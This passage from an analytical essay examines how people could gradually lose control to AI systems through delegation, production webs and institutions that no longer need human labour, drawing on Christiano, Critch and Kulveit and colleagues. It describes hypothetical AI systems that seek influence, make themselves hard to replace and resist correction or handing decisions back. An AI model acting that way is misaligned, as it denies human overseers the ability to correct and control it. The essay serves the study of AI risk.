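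Another commenter doubted that a handover of power would be such good evidence, because misaligned AI systems that had found people useful for taking over a country might keep using them while gathering more power. Finnveden partly accepted this, and asked what to call a coup whose leader believes he is in charge when the AI systems are almost guaranteed to end up in control. If the answer depends on who ends up in control, the coup becomes an AI takeover once neither the leader nor anyone else can take control back, even if the leader hasn't noticed.

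## Losing control by delegating one task at a time

People could also lose control without noticing and without anyone plotting it. Suppose an insurance company lets an AI system settle small claims because the system is faster than the staff and makes fewer mistakes. A manager approves this after correctly predicting the savings. Other insurers then have to do the same or charge more than the first company. Once the system has a good record, the company lets it settle larger claims, and later lets other systems set premiums and choose investments. Each decision helps the company that makes it and is easy for a manager to defend.

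Eventually the company hardly needs its staff. Its directors once had to take some notice of employees, who could quit, strike or tell a journalist what was going on. If the same happens in most companies and government offices, people lose the influence they had because others needed their work, although nobody has taken it by force.

### How small handovers add up

Suppose people make all of a society's important decisions now, and each year they hand over a tenth of the decisions they still make. Out of every 100 decisions, the number people still make after *t* years is

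100 × 0.9ᵗ

| Year | Decisions people still make at the end of the year | Decisions handed over that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 59 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 35 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.5 |

No single year brings a dramatic change, and the changes get smaller each year. If the public reacted to the size of each year's change, it would be most alarmed at the start, when people still made nearly all the decisions.

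The result depends heavily on whether handovers are permanent. If people also took back 5% of the AI systems' decisions each year, people would still make about 36 in 100 decisions after 20 years, and their share would level off at a third. Which decisions people keep also matters. The last 12 could be trivial, or they could include whether to take back the other 88.

People's share of decisions can fall even if they delegate nothing. If people started out making all decisions and kept making the same number while new AI activity made the total grow by 10% a year, they would make only about 15% of decisions after 20 years.

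Measurements of delegation in practice are scarce, but Google DeepMind has published some. In October 2026, it reported that AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company had therefore delegated most of the writing but much less of the direction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. It also found that people remained involved while AI automated some parts of the work.

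The 88% covers only one moment, so we can't tell from it how fast people's share is falling. It also measures involvement, which isn't the same as influence. An engineer who reads and corrects every line counts as involved in a change, but so does one who types a single sentence of instructions.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. Here the term means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next systems. Engineers could get a lot of this help and still steer most changes. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration, unless much changed in a few weeks or the two statements use different standards.

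### What people can measure, and what spreads

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI catastrophe will probably differ from the usual image, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He describes two separate mechanisms of failure, and only one of them involves anything that seeks influence.

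In Christiano's first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A hospital can train an AI system to shorten its waiting list more easily than to keep people healthy for the next thirty years, because it can count the patients on the list every day. The system might shorten the list partly by making it harder to join. If AI systems run more and more of society in this way, the world increasingly reflects the measurements, and people find it harder to push it back toward what they wanted. Christiano calls this a "slow-rolling catastrophe", which could leave people alive but irrelevant.

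The second part is about what training and competition can select for. Christiano writes that machine learning, like economies and ecosystems, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. These patterns can come to dominate a system's behavior and cause sudden breakdowns. For example, a company might try several AI systems for ordering supplies, one of which happens to store its records in a form that no other system can read. That system will be the hardest to replace, so it may outlast the others even if it didn't predict this. A system that understood the advantage of being hard to replace could pursue it in many more ways.

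In the story about measurement, people gradually lose control without anything else necessarily gaining it. In the story about greedy patterns, some AI systems gain influence and tend to keep it, which is closer to a takeover. The first process could also make the second more dangerous, because a sudden breakdown does more damage when people have forgotten how to manage without the systems that fail.

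### Production webs

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, focuses on competition between companies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, organization or AI system is the cause. In some of them, companies automate their operations and trade with other automated companies. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, a network that can make everything it needs without outside companies.

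A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that would continue even if different companies or AI systems were involved. Here, that process is the pressure to produce. If one company slowed down to protect people, others would take its customers, so replacing that company's managers or AI would change little.

Kulveit and colleagues quote a later account by Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they complete trades faster. Once these companies form a closed web of trade, they have no need to protect people for the sake of production or consumption, and they eventually become harmful. Kulveit and colleagues also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to its extinction. He mentions pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible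 causes. The estimate is a personal judgment, and the stories illustrate it but do not show that it is right.

Competition to produce can't by itself explain why, in these stories, an automated company's resources would end up being used against its owners. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could join the same network and produce just as efficiently, and its profits would go to people, who would want food and breathable air. The missing explanation might be that the AI doesn't serve the owners faithfully, or that they can't tell what it is doing.

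The harm might also fall mostly on other people. Suppose each of 100 companies can save $3 million by handing over a task, and each handover does $5 million of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 100. When one company hands over the task, its owners gain $3 million and bear only $50,000 of the damage. If every company does it, each company's owners gain $3 million but bear $5 million of damage.

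All 100 companies could predict this result perfectly and still go ahead, because a company that held back alone would give up $3 million to avoid $50,000 of damage. Better forecasts wouldn't help unless the companies could also make and enforce an agreement, or a government could do it for them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how delegation could disempower people. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a large society without it.

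In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas want wages, and because customers earn wages too. If AI did most of the work, a much smaller share of income would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

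Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be able to do the complicated tasks too. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and safety rules when they hire people, but not when they use AI. And if students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

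Wages might give little warning of this, because they could be at their highest shortly before employers stop needing workers. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In the milder one, people live well on investments or government payments, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions about what the economy does. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

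### Ideas that can spread without people

The ideas, customs and beliefs that spread most successfully in a culture aren't necessarily good for anyone, but until now they have all needed people to carry them. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do.

AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss stories. If they did most of this work, often with one another, an idea could spread widely even if it was bad for the people who encountered it. AI could also test many versions of a message to see which are hardest to resist, and do so faster than people learn to be wary of them.

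A small example has already occurred. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies behave similarly after a few lines of prompting, though they accept that the harm has been small. Sydney survived without any plan by the chatbot, because people wanted to talk about the personality and models could easily reproduce it. But people did much of the spreading, so the case doesn't show that AI systems could sustain a culture of their own.

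People might have a flourishing culture and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists there have better tools and larger audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

### Governments with another source of income

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need encouraged governments to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Even dictatorships that wanted a productive workforce had to invest in education, which helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later.

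States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government needs its people less. The government can pay off the army and a wealthy elite while collecting little tax from everyone else, who then have less bargaining power. Taxes on AI companies could put many more governments in this position. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people, if they are strong enough beforehand, though Norway's government still needs people to do nearly all of its work.

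AI could take over much of that work as well. Governments would have reasons to allow this, including lower costs and competition with rival states. Replacing human police and soldiers with AI would remove the possibility that they refuse an order, which matters even if no leader is planning a coup. AI systems might also write and interpret laws until the law became too complicated for anyone to use without AI. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing ones mean.

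### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these institutions can make things worse as easily as it can correct them. A government can regulate companies, and public opinion can change a government, but tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profited from replacing people with AI could do the same, and the extra profits would pay for more lobbying.

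Repairing one institution can also reduce people's influence over another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would make up for lost wages, but people would rely on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need their taxes. If the government also protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what voters read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help only if AI content wasn't already shaping how they voted.

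Kulveit and colleagues support this account with history and reasoning about incentives, but they don't measure how far the process has gone. They propose that researchers track AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Their argument depends on AI becoming a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role. If AI couldn't replace people in a few essential roles, such as maintaining power stations, people would keep some bargaining power.

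### Whether AI progress would continue

More recently, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticized the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power.

That assumption needs a defense, because AI development depends on chip factories, electricity, investors and reasonably stable governments. A society in serious trouble might not be able to keep building better systems. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which damage from AI builds up until some event causes an irreversible collapse. In the milder scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, the economy booms while people lose influence, and nothing would obviously stop AI from improving. But AI progress could still end for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of money or energy.

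### Whether people would notice and stop it

A slow process gives people many chances to interrupt it. If there were a 10% chance each year that voters would become alarmed and reverse the handovers, the process would have only about a 12% chance of running for 20 years. A sudden takeover would have to escape notice for much less time. However, the yearly chance of a reversal would probably fall as people lost the influence they needed to bring one about.

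Noticing a problem also doesn't always lead to a solution. Scientists predicted both the damage to the ozone layer and the warming caused by greenhouse gases. Governments quickly phased out most of the chemicals that harmed the ozone layer, because industry could develop affordable substitutes. They have been far slower to cut greenhouse gases, which come from much more of the economy. Limiting delegation to AI looks more like cutting greenhouse gases, because people delegate to save time and money.

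Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect such limits to be mostly temporary, because the more value is lost by following a rule, the more companies gain by getting around it. If only one country adopted strict limits, it could also fall behind others whose people had less influence. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Temporary limits could still be valuable if they gave people time to find a better solution.

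AI advisers might make it easier to notice the problem in time. A government could ask a capable AI system what would happen over the next thirty years if current trends continued, and an honest system might give a clear warning. Kulveit and colleagues recommend better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests as quickly as other AI systems act. These possibilities are a strong reply to the claim that nobody could see the total effect of the handovers.

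It is a weaker reply to the claim that nobody could stop them. The 100 companies in the earlier example would get the same warning but still have a reason to go ahead. People who could no longer judge complicated policies would also have to trust the adviser or ask another AI system to check it. An adviser could help more by negotiating an agreement among the companies than by predicting what would happen without one. But it could propose a good agreement only if it could predict how the companies would respond, so AI systems that can't forecast would be of little use.

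### Owners, voters and the last step

Even after handing most decisions to AI systems, people might still own the AI companies and elect the government. Shareholders can dismiss a company's directors, and a parliament can repeal a law. If the AI systems obey the law and their owners, these formal powers should be enough to take the decisions back.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that an early advantage can disappear, but because the aristocracy lost its power to other people, it doesn't show that AI systems could take people's property or ignore their votes.

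People could also keep formal power that is useless in practice. A shareholder, for example, can vote against a strategy only if she understands it well enough to object. Property may also be divided very unequally, so owners could keep control of AI while most people had no say. That would be a concentration of power among people rather than an AI takeover.

If people's formal powers still worked, they might lose control only until they decided to use those powers. Someone could therefore argue that control would be lost irreversibly only if AI systems sought power, because obedient systems would hand decisions back when told to. Christiano's greedy patterns could resist handing them back, and Critch's production web would not need people's permission to keep operating.

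A handover could also become hard to reverse if people lost the skills to do the work themselves. Suppose hospitals let AI read all medical scans and stop training radiologists. Twenty years later the government wants people to read scans again, but few know how, and training new radiologists takes about a decade. The AI systems would obey an order to stop, but the order would leave patients without diagnoses. If food, electricity and defense depended on AI in the same way, perhaps no government would dare to give the order. In principle, a government could still take back one task at a time if it were willing to wait, so this kind of dependence would be permanent only if something kept blocking the attempt.

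People and institutions that benefit from the arrangement could do the blocking. Kulveit and colleagues describe governments whose AI systems predict unrest and prevent it. Those systems could be doing exactly what officials asked. No AI would need a goal of gaining power, but somebody or something in the government would be working to keep power, and its AI systems would be predicting unrest.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, none of which causes a defining event alone. But it also describes a critical event that triggers a catastrophe after smaller disruptions have weakened society. This event might be a financial crash, a war or a failure of widely used software. It could make a gradual loss of control permanent without anyone intending it, but it could also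 alert people to the problem while they still had time to act.

### Active and passive loss of control

Delegation leads, at least at first, to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control. The insurance company's directors have stopped checking the system's decisions, although it hides nothing from them. The loss of control would become active if a system that nobody was checking began to resist correction. People who had relied on it for years would then be poorly placed to respond.

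Some definitions of loss of control don't fit the gradual case well. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* summarizes it as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could be disempowered even while each AI system does what its developer or owner intended. A company's directors might be able to switch off all its AI systems, but not without losing too much business to competitors that kept theirs. Somebody would still control each system, but people as a group could no longer change the systems' combined effect on them.

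People who are content to delegate their decisions and could take them back have not lost control, but they have lost it if they want those decisions back and can't get them. Losing control is a takeover in the broad sense only if AI systems now make the decisions that shape humanity's future. In some of the scenarios, it would be more accurate to say that nobody makes those decisions, and that the outcome emerges from competition among companies and states.

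The condition that a takeover must be against human wishes is also hard to apply, because people agreed to each handover but may not have wanted the combined result. Someone can likewise choose to take out many small loans without wanting to go bankrupt. If people tried to take back control of these decisions and couldn't, the outcome would be against their wishes from then on, even if they had been happy with it before.

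### Whether this happens without prediction

The argument that a takeover needs a planner assumes that it takes a long chain of novel actions, and that very few such chains would work. Delegation doesn't fit that description well. Most handovers resemble earlier ones, and their order hardly matters. An economy could automate insurance before shipping, or the other way round. A company whose first attempt goes badly can rehire its staff and try again with a better system. Each successful step usually pays for itself, and feedback works best when each step is rewarded. A great many sequences of ordinary business decisions lead toward a loss of control, so nobody needs to find a rare one that works.

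But the process involves many predictions. Managers estimate savings, investors estimate profits, and AI systems estimate what customers will buy. There may be no prediction of the combined effect, or at least none that guides anybody's actions. Delegation could therefore lead to a takeover that no system planned, but that takeover would still involve predictions.

Such an example would have to involve the same handovers, but to AI systems that relied only on learned responses. Such systems might be able to run a large part of the economy. The theorems about world models concern single agents that can pursue many different goals, while an economy could use thousands of specialized systems, each trained for one job. One could settle claims and another could route trucks, and neither would need to compare possible futures.

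Other jobs would be much harder to hand over in this way. Running a company means responding to new competitors, laws and technologies, and learned responses often fail when the rules change. Managers would have less reason to give up those decisions, and a company that used AI planners would probably outcompete one that didn't. A developer could slow the handovers by building models that can't forecast, because such models would be worse substitutes for people. Checking that models have no plans to seize power would not slow the handovers in the same way, and might speed them up, since managers will delegate more readily to systems they trust.
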